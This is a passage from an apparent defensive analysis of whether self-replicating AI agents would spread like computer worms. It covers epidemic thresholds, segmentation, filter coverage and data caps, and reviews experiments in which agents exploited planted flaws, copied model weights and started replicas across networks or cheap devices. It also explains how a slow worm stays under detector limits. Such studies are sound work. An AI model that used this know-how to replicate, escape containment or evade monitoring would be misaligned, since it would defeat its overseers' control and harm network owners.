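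The gap arises because address blocking must stop each infected machine separately. At three contacts an hour, an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find a victim. If it is blocked sooner, each machine infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. With content filtering, the first detected infection supplies a pattern that stops all later ones, so the outbreak's size depends only on how far the worm has spread before filtering starts. In two hours, one infection grows to about 400 on average, or roughly 0.1% of the vulnerable machines.

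Faster worms leave much less time. If a worm makes 100 attempts a second, limiting it to 10% of vulnerable machines requires starting address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering must start within 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that the response would have to be automatic.

Content filtering also works only if every copy of the worm looks the same. Moore and colleagues noted that otherwise each copy would need its own pattern, and content filtering would do no better than address blocking. An AI agent that writes a new attack for each target comes close to this case, so defenders facing one should probably plan on the shorter time limit for address blocking.

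But that limit is only 20 minutes for a worm as fast as Code Red. The general rule for address blocking is to cut off each infected machine before it infects, on average, one other. If an agent needs a day to infect its next machine, defenders have about a day. The Toronto prototype took days to spread through half of a small network, so people would have had time to act if they had noticed it.

### How much filters must cover

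No defence runs on every machine on the internet, so Moore and colleagues also tested partial deployment. They placed 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the July 2001 internet, which consisted of more than 11,000 separately run networks. They then simulated some of these networks filtering the worm's content, with a reaction time of two hours.

When three quarters of the networks protected their own customers, the worm still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the largest internet providers contained it much better, because these providers also carry traffic between other networks. With filters at the 20 largest, the worm infected only a minority of vulnerable machines, and with filters at the 40 largest, it infected less than 5%.

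No reaction time was short enough to contain faster worms. A worm that made 100 attempts a second infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines even when the 100 largest providers all filtered it and reacted in less than a second. Filters at those providers could hold a worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only if it made no more than about 30 attempts a second. When half of the customer networks filtered instead, the limit was two attempts a second.

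Even gaps this small let a worm keep spreading, as a rough calculation shows. The 100 largest providers covered 98.9% of the paths between individual vulnerable machines. If a worm makes 100 attempts a second and filters block 98.9% of them, about one still gets through every second. If the gaps were spread evenly, infections would double about every two hours and multiply by about 3,000 in a day. Without any filters, they would double in less than a minute and a half. Coverage of 98.9% therefore slows the worm without stopping it, which helps a great deal if somebody uses the extra time.

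### The epidemic threshold inside an organisation

A single organisation can try to stop an outbreak from growing by keeping the average number of new infections per infected machine below one, the epidemic threshold. For a worm that guesses addresses, that average is the number of addresses each infected machine tries multiplied by the share of addresses that are vulnerable.

Weaver, Staniford and Paxson proposed cells that limit the number of attempts to about ten. They also suggested an easy way to lower the share of vulnerable addresses. A company with 65,536 workstations could scatter them at random over a private range of about 16.8 million addresses. Even if every workstation were vulnerable, only one address in 256 would belong to one.

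The table shows what happens if each cell holds one machine and every attempt stays inside the company.

| Vulnerable addresses | Average infected by each machine in ten attempts | Outcome of one infection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 0.04 | Dies out, almost always at once |
| 1 in 20 | 0.5 | Dies out after about two machines in total |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | On the threshold |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | Usually grows to about 80% of vulnerable machines |

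*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proves a version of this rule that allows for chance. It models an outbreak as a family tree in which each infected machine infects a random number of others. If a share *p* of addresses is vulnerable, the worm is certain to die out only when each machine is limited to at most 1/*p* attempts. Above that limit it may still die out by chance, as it does about one time in six in the last row of the table.

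For Code Red, the limit is 11,930 attempts per machine. At ten attempts a second, a machine reaches that number in about 20 minutes, which matches the time limit Moore and colleagues found for address blocking. With a slightly lower cap of 10,000 attempts, Sellke and colleagues calculated a 99% chance that Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 machines in total.

Few ordinary machines contact close to 10,000 different addresses in a month, so this cap would rarely interfere with normal use. The cap can be that high only because vulnerable machines were rare on the internet as a whole. In a company where one address in five is vulnerable, the limit is five attempts, which would often cut off people doing their work.

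Patching is the other way to get below the threshold. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule from vaccination to ransomware. If each infected machine would infect *R* others in an unprotected network, defenders need to protect more than 1 − 1/*R* of the machines. That is just over half of them when *R* is two and more than 90% when *R* is ten. The paper recommends using such numbers during an incident only as a rough sign of whether it is getting better or worse.

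Larger cells weaken the protection. If a cell contains 30 vulnerable machines and the device cuts off each machine separately, the worm can infect all 30 without crossing the device, and each then gets ten attempts at the rest of the company. If one address in 256 is vulnerable, those 300 attempts reach 1.2 vulnerable machines on average. The outbreak would then grow from cell to cell, although it would die out with one machine per cell.

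A worm can also stay under a detector's limit by slowing down. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson considered a company network of 65,536 addresses with 256 vulnerable machines, and a worm that aimed half its attempts at addresses inside that network. If the detector ignored anything slower than one attempt a second, infections could double every 8.5 minutes and reach all the vulnerable machines in under two hours. With a limit of one attempt a minute, infections would take 8.5 hours to double.

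They also simulated devices that warned each other, so that whenever one device cut off a machine, the others became slightly stricter. The threshold hardly moved, but above it the worm infected a much smaller share of machines. But false alarms also make every device stricter, which produces more false alarms. An intruder who controlled several cells could use this to shut down much of the network.

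Even above the threshold, isolated segments limit the damage from an outbreak. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves this for a fleet of AI agents connected at random. If each compromised agent compromises two others on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into ten equal, isolated segments limits an outbreak that starts in one place to about 8% of the fleet. The proof requires that nothing crosses between segments, a condition that the administrator's credential NotPetya stole at Maersk would have broken.

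### Targets that an agent chooses

All these calculations except the last assume that a worm picks addresses more or less at random. An agent could instead read an infected machine's list of regular contacts and try only those.

*A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, by Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, simulated a worm with a milder preference of this kind. The network had 100 groups of ten machines, and a gateway at the edge of each group limited how many new connections a machine could make outside it. The limit slowed fast worms that chose targets at random, but it did almost nothing against slow worms, or against worms of any speed that aimed 90% of their attempts at their own group.

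Sharing alerts between gateways worked better against most of the worms that preferred nearby machines. It failed against the fastest worm that chose targets at random, which infected about 80% of machines before enough gateways had responded. Combining alerts with the connection limit stopped that worm early. But Porras and colleagues assumed that gateways never missed an attack, and detection is likely to be the hardest part of containing an AI agent.

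Counting failed connections is the part of the 2004 design that carries over worst to AI agents. The counter goes up when a machine tries to connect and gets no answer, and down when it gets one. An agent that contacts machines it knows to exist usually gets an answer, so the counter goes down even if the agent then fails to break in, and the device might never cut it off.

The threshold does not depend on scanning. Savage, one of the researchers behind the 2003 simulations, listed several refinements of the epidemic model in a set of lecture slides and wrote that "the bottom line is the same". Spread still depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed and how often the worm makes one. An agent that chooses its targets well makes each attempt far more likely to succeed. In the company where one address in 256 is vulnerable, ten random attempts produce 0.04 infections on average. If an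 agent could break into half of the machines on its host's contact list, ten attempts on that list would produce an average of five.

Reducing the number of machines an agent can enter still helps, because it lowers the agent's chance of success. Wide coverage with micro-segmentation also helps, and it works without detection. If each computer can connect to only four others, and the agent can break into one in five of those, it infects an average of 0.8 machines from each infected computer, even if it tries them all. Choosing targets cleverly doesn't help the agent, because it has so few to choose from. If it can break into half of them, the average rises to two and the outbreak grows, so the company needs both measures.

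Reaction time matters as much as before, but instead of failed connections, defenders need some other sign of trouble, such as a login from a machine that has no reason to make one.

### Networks with hubs

The simple model also assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every machine is equally likely to contact every other. *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) tested the model against recordings of WannaCry running in an isolated set of virtual machines with 15 different settings. The simple model fitted worst in all 15, and a version in which infected machines could go quiet for a time or recover fitted best in 14.

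A study of communication between machines inside a large retail company found that most had few connections and a small number had very many. In one simulation on a network of about 61,000 machines, malware infected 97% when nothing was protected. Securing the 50 machines with the most connections, or 0.08% of the total, cut this to 1%. Securing machines at random does little in such a network, because nearly all of those chosen have few connections.

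This result is much more hopeful than those of the internet simulations, where gaps of about 1% were enough for a fast worm to spread. But Chernikova and colleagues let the malware travel only between machines that already communicated. On a flat network it could try any machine, and protecting the busiest 50 would achieve far less. Their simulation also assumed that malware could not enter a secured machine. The finding applies best to a company that already restricts its traffic and wants to know which machines to protect first.

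A traffic diagram does not always show which parts of a network are hubs. Flowerday and colleagues count login systems, software distribution tools and privileged accounts among them, and compare a single privileged account to a highly infectious patient. Maersk's administrator account is an example of such a hub.

Spread among AI agents can be just as uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes experiments in which an attack passed between agents through what they shared, rather than from machine to machine. Of 318 infected agents, 53% infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the infections. The three most active infected 19, 16 and 12 others. When spread is this uneven, an outbreak can easily die out in one test and grow large in the next, so a few tests without a large outbreak are weak evidence that a boundary works.

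### Agents that work together

In the simple model, infected machines act independently, so ten of them are just ten times as productive as one. This assumption may also fail for agents, because they could share what they learn about a network and solve problems together that none could solve alone.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) analyzes how cooperation between agents would change the threshold. When agents act alone, their numbers grow if each produces, on average, more than one new agent before defenders or other causes remove it, regardless of the group's size. When agents work together, a larger group is more likely to succeed at each attempt to expand, so there is a critical size below which groups shrink and above which they grow.

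In one illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks. The success rate rises slowly with group size and reaches 20% at about 463 agents. Groups larger than that keep growing. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would conclude that the agents could not sustain themselves.

The theory has not been tested on real populations of replicating agents, and the figures are invented to show the effect. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one. In practice, 500 agents might be much easier to notice than 16, which would raise the critical size or eliminate it.

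If this is right, defenders have another reason to act early, because a group of replicas that would die out today might sustain itself once it has grown. Even a filter that had failed to stop agents from spreading between segments could help by blocking communication between them, which could keep each group too small to sustain itself.

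## What changes when the code adapts to each target

Patching keeps out a worm that depends on a fixed set of flaws, but an AI agent can look for whatever weakness each machine has. That could remove one of the main reasons large worms have become rare.

### Why large worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), list 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017, 13 of which appeared by 2004. The list comes from a dataset that includes a worm only if a public source put its damage above $800 million. They suspect many of those figures are exaggerated, but they found no reason to think the exaggeration had changed over the years, so they accept that the decline in major worms is real.

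Most of the early worms travelled by email, which almost every firewall allowed, and many needed someone to open an attachment. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that by the following year caught more than 90% of junk mail. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%.

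Since then, Halstead and Righetti argue, a worm's author has needed what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit requires no action by the user, lets the attacker run any program with at least administrator privileges, and works on software found on more than ten million systems. Only five of the 17 worms used one, but those five include the three most recent: Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya.

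Their best evidence comes from 2017. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya by 2012 and used it for espionage for at least five years. Hackers leaked it in April 2017. WannaCry appeared four weeks later, and NotPetya within eleven weeks of the leak. In February, before the leak, researchers had found an early version of WannaCry that had no means of spreading, which suggests the exploit was the missing part.

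NotPetya fits this account less well, because its developers started work in December 2016 and may have had the stolen tools before the public did. Two worms are also a small sample. Still, the survey respondents broadly agreed with Halstead and Righetti that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other steps in making such a worm.

### How much AI could add to the risk

To estimate the danger, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that a given class of attacker could launch a data-destroying worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to, and then by the likely damage. For example, a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack in a given year gives an expected loss of $2 billion.

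They then suppose that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In their model, this raises the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who scored highly in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, eight of them experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, only four of them experts. Under the same assumption about AI, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

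These numbers rest on weak evidence. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The questions were mostly hypothetical, so nobody will be able to check most of the answers against real outcomes. Respondents also disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

The survey was also soon out of date, because it took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. The median expert had expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think AI has met their standard, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight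 model of similar ability would meet it.

Their model also leaves out worms that can change their own code after release. Expert reviewers suggested that such a worm might do comparable harm without an elite exploit, and Halstead and Righetti accept that less capable AI could then pose the danger. An elite exploit is valuable because it uses a single flaw to open millions of machines, so a program that can find a different way into each machine needs it less.

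### The Toronto experiment

The prototype worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* had no single exploit that worked on every machine. Guan and colleagues released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 servers, workstations and small connected devices. The machines ran different operating systems, and each had at least one planted weakness. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In each of 15 runs, the worm operated for seven days without human help.

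On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines per run, or 70% of the network, and installed a working replica on 20.4 of them, or 62%. The copies reached an average of five generations, and seven in two of the runs. (The paper gives the share of machines controlled as 73.8%, but that figure divides by the 31.3 machines whose weakness the agent had identified.)

The success rates for single attempts were lower.

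| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | – | 100% |
| Identified its weakness | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Gained control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Started a replica | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The worm needed about three attempts for each new replica, but it still infected most of the network because another replica could later attack a machine that had resisted the first. A defence that stops two out of three attacks therefore does little against a program that can keep attacking.

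When the agent identified a weakness but could not gain control, about two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code, a problem that better models should reduce.

Some of the planted weaknesses were known software flaws, which a patch would fix. Others were general weaknesses, such as default passwords and careless configuration, that an owner can't fix just by installing an update. Once the agent had identified the weakness, it did about equally well against both kinds. Counting every machine equally, it gained control 52% of the time with the known flaws and 55% with the others.

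Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agent could look up published information about these flaws during the run, and it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, and many organisations still had not installed it. An agent that can use a flaw within days of publication would leave organisations much less time to patch.

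### What the flat network leaves open

The Toronto network was flat and had no active firewall or detection software. Real networks usually have some of these defences, and many of their machines have no weakness that an agent of this ability could exploit.

The worm made about 64 attempts in each week-long run, and roughly a third produced a replica. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, the same number of attempts would have produced, by a rough estimate, two replicas instead of 20. The real number could be higher if the agent gave up quickly on secure machines, or lower because a worm with fewer replicas makes fewer attempts.

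The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and at first the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially. One possible explanation is that extra replicas had to share computing power, because Guan and colleagues ran the model on a shared pool of processors. But a small network also leaves little room for exponential growth.

Because the main runs used the shared pool, they did not test a worm running entirely on hardware it had captured. Guan and colleagues tested this separately, and the agent set up both the model and a replica on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. They note that a real outbreak starting from a single suitable machine might spread more slowly than theirs did.

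The main limitation for segmentation is that all 15 runs used the flat network, so Guan and colleagues' case for micro-segmentation rests on general security principles. A direct test would divide the same network into segments, release the same worm, and count how many machines it still reached.

### Attacks across divided networks

The closest evidence comes from tests in which an agent must move through several machines but does not have to copy itself. Researchers run these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

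Incalmo is a well-known set of tests. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking, Incalmo's developers built ten networks of 25 to 50 machines based partly on reports of real attacks. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 version in which the agent succeeded in 37 of 40 networks. The survey also describes five tasks in another benchmark, PACEbench, that pose the basic problem segmentation creates for an intruder, because the agent has no direct connection to the internal network and must take over an outer machine first.

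Even capable agents often fail partway through. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested leading agents on 1,148 simulated networks. Between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that got past the first machine failed to complete the route. Each further machine gives the agent another chance to fail, so segmenting a network has some value even when a route through it exists.

Results from AISI, the British institute behind RepliBench, show how quickly this protection is shrinking. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate parts of a network). A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts. The model was also the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

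Both ranges gave the agent initial access and had no defenders. The Last Ones also contained a route that its designers had planted. Completing that range shows that an agent can find a way across several subnets when one exists, but provides little evidence about how it would fare at a boundary with no way through.

Open-weight models are not far behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. The model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

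AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One policy in GovAI's survey would give trusted defenders access to a new model four months before anyone could download it. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, but the current lag may already give defenders little more than that.

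The most recent report, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes a range with stronger security and no planted route. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results show what they can do rather than what OpenAI lets the public do with them.

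Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168. Defenders should therefore be careful about relying on the Toronto worm's slow pace.

A setup error limits what Zero Energy can show about boundaries. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they started as intruders with a foothold. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

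Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about perimeter firewalls but much stronger evidence about what happens after one fails. The range followed many standard defensive practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed its design, but an agent with a foothold still found its own way through every time. However, the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but nobody was there to respond to an attack.

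None of these tests required the agent to install a copy of itself on each machine. A worm would also have to do that, which makes its task harder. But a worm gets many attempts from many machines, so it can spread with a lower success rate than a single intruder needs.

### When somebody is defending

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares how often AI attackers succeeded with and without defenders. Without defenders, they succeeded in 41–100% of cases, depending on the network and the model. When AI agents defended the same kinds of network, the attackers' success rate fell to 0–55%.

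In a simulated military network of 15 machines, the defender kept the attacker out of every machine for 48 minutes. That is encouraging, but it is short compared with the more than 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to solve Zero Energy. In a simulated company network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. This is closer to delay than containment, though the extra time could allow people to step in.

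Monitoring made the most difference. Every time an attacker moved from one machine to another, it relied on a credential. NotPetya at Maersk and Conficker in ordinary offices spread in much the same way, so controlling what each credential opens looks as important against agents as it was against those worms.

Defenders may find it harder to use AI on a real network. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that attackers can use AI more freely. An AI defender in a simulation can disconnect any machine it suspects, but in a hospital, disconnecting the wrong one could interrupt patients' care. Managers may therefore insist that a person approve each decision, which would slow the response.

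The expected rise in attacks has not clearly appeared so far. Martin wrote in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The Zero Energy results came later, and attackers may take time to adopt new tools.

### Patching one flaw and limiting reach

Adaptation most weakens the defense of finding the flaw a worm uses and patching it everywhere. Suppose a company has 20 different weaknesses, each on 2% of its machines and scattered independently. A worm that can exploit only one of them can enter 2% of the machines, and a single patch shuts it out. An agent that can exploit all 20 can enter about 33% of the machines, and still about 32% after the same patch.

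Broad improvements still work. If the company halves each of those weaknesses, the agent can enter about 18% of the machines. But the company must quickly correct passwords and settings as well as install updates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after Zero Energy the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

Limiting which machines can connect to each other loses less of its effectiveness when the code adapts, because an agent cannot directly attack a machine it cannot reach, however many weaknesses that machine has. A company still needs broad security improvements, because an outbreak can grow even when each machine connects to only a few others, if most of those others are vulnerable.

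A machine that an agent cannot reach directly may still be within reach in several steps. In the furniture company, an office laptop may have no connection to the workshop saws but be able to open the accounts server. If that server can connect to a design computer, and the design computer to the saws, the filters allow a route of three steps. A worm that can enter one machine in 50 has about an eight in a million chance of getting through all three. For an agent that can enter one in three, the chance is nearly 4%. (Real machines often share the same flaws, so a traditional worm would usually do better than this.)

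Companies have often been able to tolerate such indirect routes because few worms could exploit every machine along them. Whether a route exists matters much more against an agent. If none does, the agent, like earlier worms, has to depend on someone carrying it across or on a connection missing from the company's records. It could also look for a flaw in the filter, which is itself a computer running software. None of the outbreaks described earlier relied on such a flaw, but those worms could not search for new ones.

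## Do a model's size and need for hardware slow its spread?

Once a self-contained replica reaches a new machine, it needs its model's weights to run there. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network message. In Palisade's experiment, Air and colleagues had agents copy a model with about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than 300 million times Slammer's size. The specialists who consider worms a poor guide to AI agents rely heavily on this difference. The larger size helps defenders, but much less on a fast network, and not at all if the agent doesn't need to move the weights.

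### How long the weights take to move

A 119-gigabyte file (952 billion bits) would take about 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 million bits a second (20 Mbit/s). It would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and about 16 minutes at 1,000 Mbit/s, a common speed inside offices and data centres. Other traffic would lengthen these times somewhat, but an agent could still copy the file between two machines in the same office in minutes.

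A cap on outgoing data makes far more difference than a slow connection. Suppose the furniture company lets each computer send 5 gigabytes a day over the internet, which is plenty for orders and drawings. Sending the file then takes 24 days, however fast the connection is.

A delay that long could keep an outbreak below the epidemic threshold. In the Palisade experiments each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. With enough targets, a replica that went unnoticed that long could make 240 to 480 copies, one after another. Under the cap, it would still be sending its first. But half of intrusions take longer to detect, and a replica that survived for three months would finish three copies, so the cap helps only if somebody is looking for intruders in the meantime.

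A cap at the perimeter also leaves gaps. It doesn't slow copying between machines inside the network, so internal filters would need their own caps. It also doesn't cover downloads. When the target fetches the weights from a public site, as in some of Palisade's runs, the attacking machine's network sends almost nothing. Some machines also need an exemption, such as a server that backs up its files to the cloud every night.

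The size of the model matters as much as the cap. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), Saxton describes running a one-billion-parameter model whose compressed file was 768 megabytes. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the leading companies' models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill about 5,000 gigabytes.

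| Weights | At 20 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1,000 Mbit/s | With a cap of 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 GB (Saxton's small model) | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds | Same day |
| 119 GB (Palisade's largest) | 13 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 16 minutes | 24 days |
| 5,000 GB (5 trillion parameters) | 23 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 2.7 years |

Caps therefore work best against the copying of very large models that companies keep on their own servers. They hardly slow the smallest models, and they don't slow a worm like Slammer at all, since 5 gigabytes is enough for 13 million copies of it.

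### Copying large models in Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues built four web applications, each with one planted weakness of a common type: a bypassable hash check, unsafe page templates, unsafe database queries, or broken access control. Each application also held a working login for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The agent had to find the weakness, obtain the login, copy the weights to the machine and get the model answering requests. The researchers ran more than 1,000 trials with 22 versions of the instructions.

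The table gives results for the first target. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 copied the 119-gigabyte Qwen model rather than themselves.

| Agent | Working replicas | Success when the agent did not refuse | Success counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

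Replicas of the larger Qwen model then attacked further machines, and succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second and 6% on the third. They gained administrator access in at least 94% of those runs, and most of the failures came later, while handing the job to a second agent, copying the weights or starting the model. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after the handover mainly to transfers that timed out and agents that filled their context windows. The size of the file probably slowed the agents, but more by making installation long and awkward than by using up the network's bandwidth.

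Better agents have largely overcome this problem. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained administrator access in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied the same weights in 35 of 36. The open models improved too. One with 35 billion parameters never produced a working replica, but its successor of the same size produced one in 13% of runs. Larger models are no longer reliably better at replicating, as the best result among the open models came from the smallest of them, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

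None of these tests put a boundary between the machines. Most runs took place in two compartments of a single server, joined by a private network, so the weights never crossed an outside network. The four-machine chain crossed the public internet, but it used the 27-billion-parameter model, and each machine accepted both web traffic and remote logins from outside. A firewall that allowed web traffic but blocked outside logins would have let the agent make its first connection but not the login it usually needed to copy itself. The tests also set no limit on data transfer. The researchers stopped the chain after three copies, when the last replica was running and could have attacked another machine.

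Every target also had a suitable graphics processor, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with such processors that an agent can reach and break into. In the simple model of an outbreak, rare hardware has the same effect as rare vulnerabilities. The simulated worm based on Code Red doubled every 14 minutes. If only one in a thousand of the vulnerable machines could run it, it would double about every ten days.

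A company can list the machines that could run a capable model and put them behind the strictest filters. But a replica is also hardest to spot on those machines, because their users routinely move very large files and start new models.

### Cheap devices instead of data centres

The shortage of suitable hardware would matter less if replicas could run on ordinary household electronics. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic conclude that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

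They tested the parts of the process separately. In one demonstration they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, since no single box had enough memory for it. Saxton reports that the model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of text, often short words) a second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 60,000 tokens to take over one device would need about 43 hours.

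A second test measured whether an agent could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. A nine-billion-parameter model did this on eight of nine hardware types. A conventional worm runs only on the systems its author prepared it for, so this ability could greatly widen the range of machines an outbreak can use.

The third test was the closest to a worm. Nolan describes a simulated network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with an agent on one of them instructed to spread. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model larger than those the study focused on, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

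These results don't show a complete replicator. The model that ran on the TV boxes did not spread, and the model that spread did so on simulated devices. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that the agents also installed a different, smaller model rather than themselves. Saxton quotes the paper: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

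Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, was harsher. Nolan quotes him calling the experiment "engineered to succeed", because Anthropic's own software launched the agents with instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. The missing passwords may be the least serious of these points, because many real devices are nearly as open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines that used no AI, took over more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. The help with launching matters more, since a replica outside the experiment would have to start each copy itself. Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound because of the open access.

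Later generations could be more dangerous than the first. When small models left notes for the copies that came after them, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. If each replica had time for two attempts, it would produce 0.9 others on average at the 45% rate, and the outbreak would die out. At 84%, it would produce about 1.7, and the outbreak would grow. A test that ended after the first generation or two could therefore miss the danger. Red Code reports that a more capable model acting as an adviser made no measurable difference.

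For now, slow hardware gives defenders a lot of time. Red Code estimates that preparing a device takes 28 to 51 hours with the nine-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter model. If infections doubled every three days, one infected device would become two million in about two months. Anthropic's researchers suggest that internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine those customers. Providers that did this within a day or so of each infection could keep most replicas from copying themselves even once.

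Many household devices, however, are unmonitored. A company's staff may notice an unusual transfer, but the owner of a TV box may notice only that films have started to stutter. Quarantine would also need many providers to take part, the same difficulty that made filters fail in the simulations of Code Red. Zhou and Freeman also point out that defenders could not shut down such an outbreak from any central place.

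Even a huge outbreak on such devices would have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that a network as large as Kimwolf, with two million hijacked boxes, would match only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Palisade used two H100s to run its largest model, so the whole network would have the computing power of about 20 servers like Palisade's.

Saxton tried a much smaller model, with one billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls some of the lights at home. It wrote 13 tokens a second, faster than Saxton could read, and the computer kept doing its normal job. The model passed six of eight simple checks. In one failure, Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control, and it produced a command for a garage light that did not exist. The computer did not have enough spare memory to run the four-billion-parameter version. The test involved no hacking or copying, but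 it illustrates the present trade-off, in which a model small enough to move in minutes and run unnoticed is still prone to basic mistakes.

That trade-off is changing quickly. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after. The estimate extends a trend and could easily be wrong by months, but Palisade's results point in the same direction. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) likewise says that a current large model spreading covertly would be easy to detect, but that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

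### Leaving the weights behind

A dependent replica doesn't need to copy the model's weights or find hardware to run them, because it calls a model that runs elsewhere. The essay *personality self replicators* describes agents of this kind, whose character and memory sit in a few text files. A participant in the essay's discussion expected early examples to call the leading commercial models over the internet, and later ones to run their own open models as those improve.

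A network boundary can block an agent's calls to its model, but a cap on traffic volume would rarely stop them. If an agent makes 500 calls for each machine it attacks and sends 50 kilobytes with each call, it sends 25 megabytes per machine, or 0.5% of a daily limit of 5 gigabytes.

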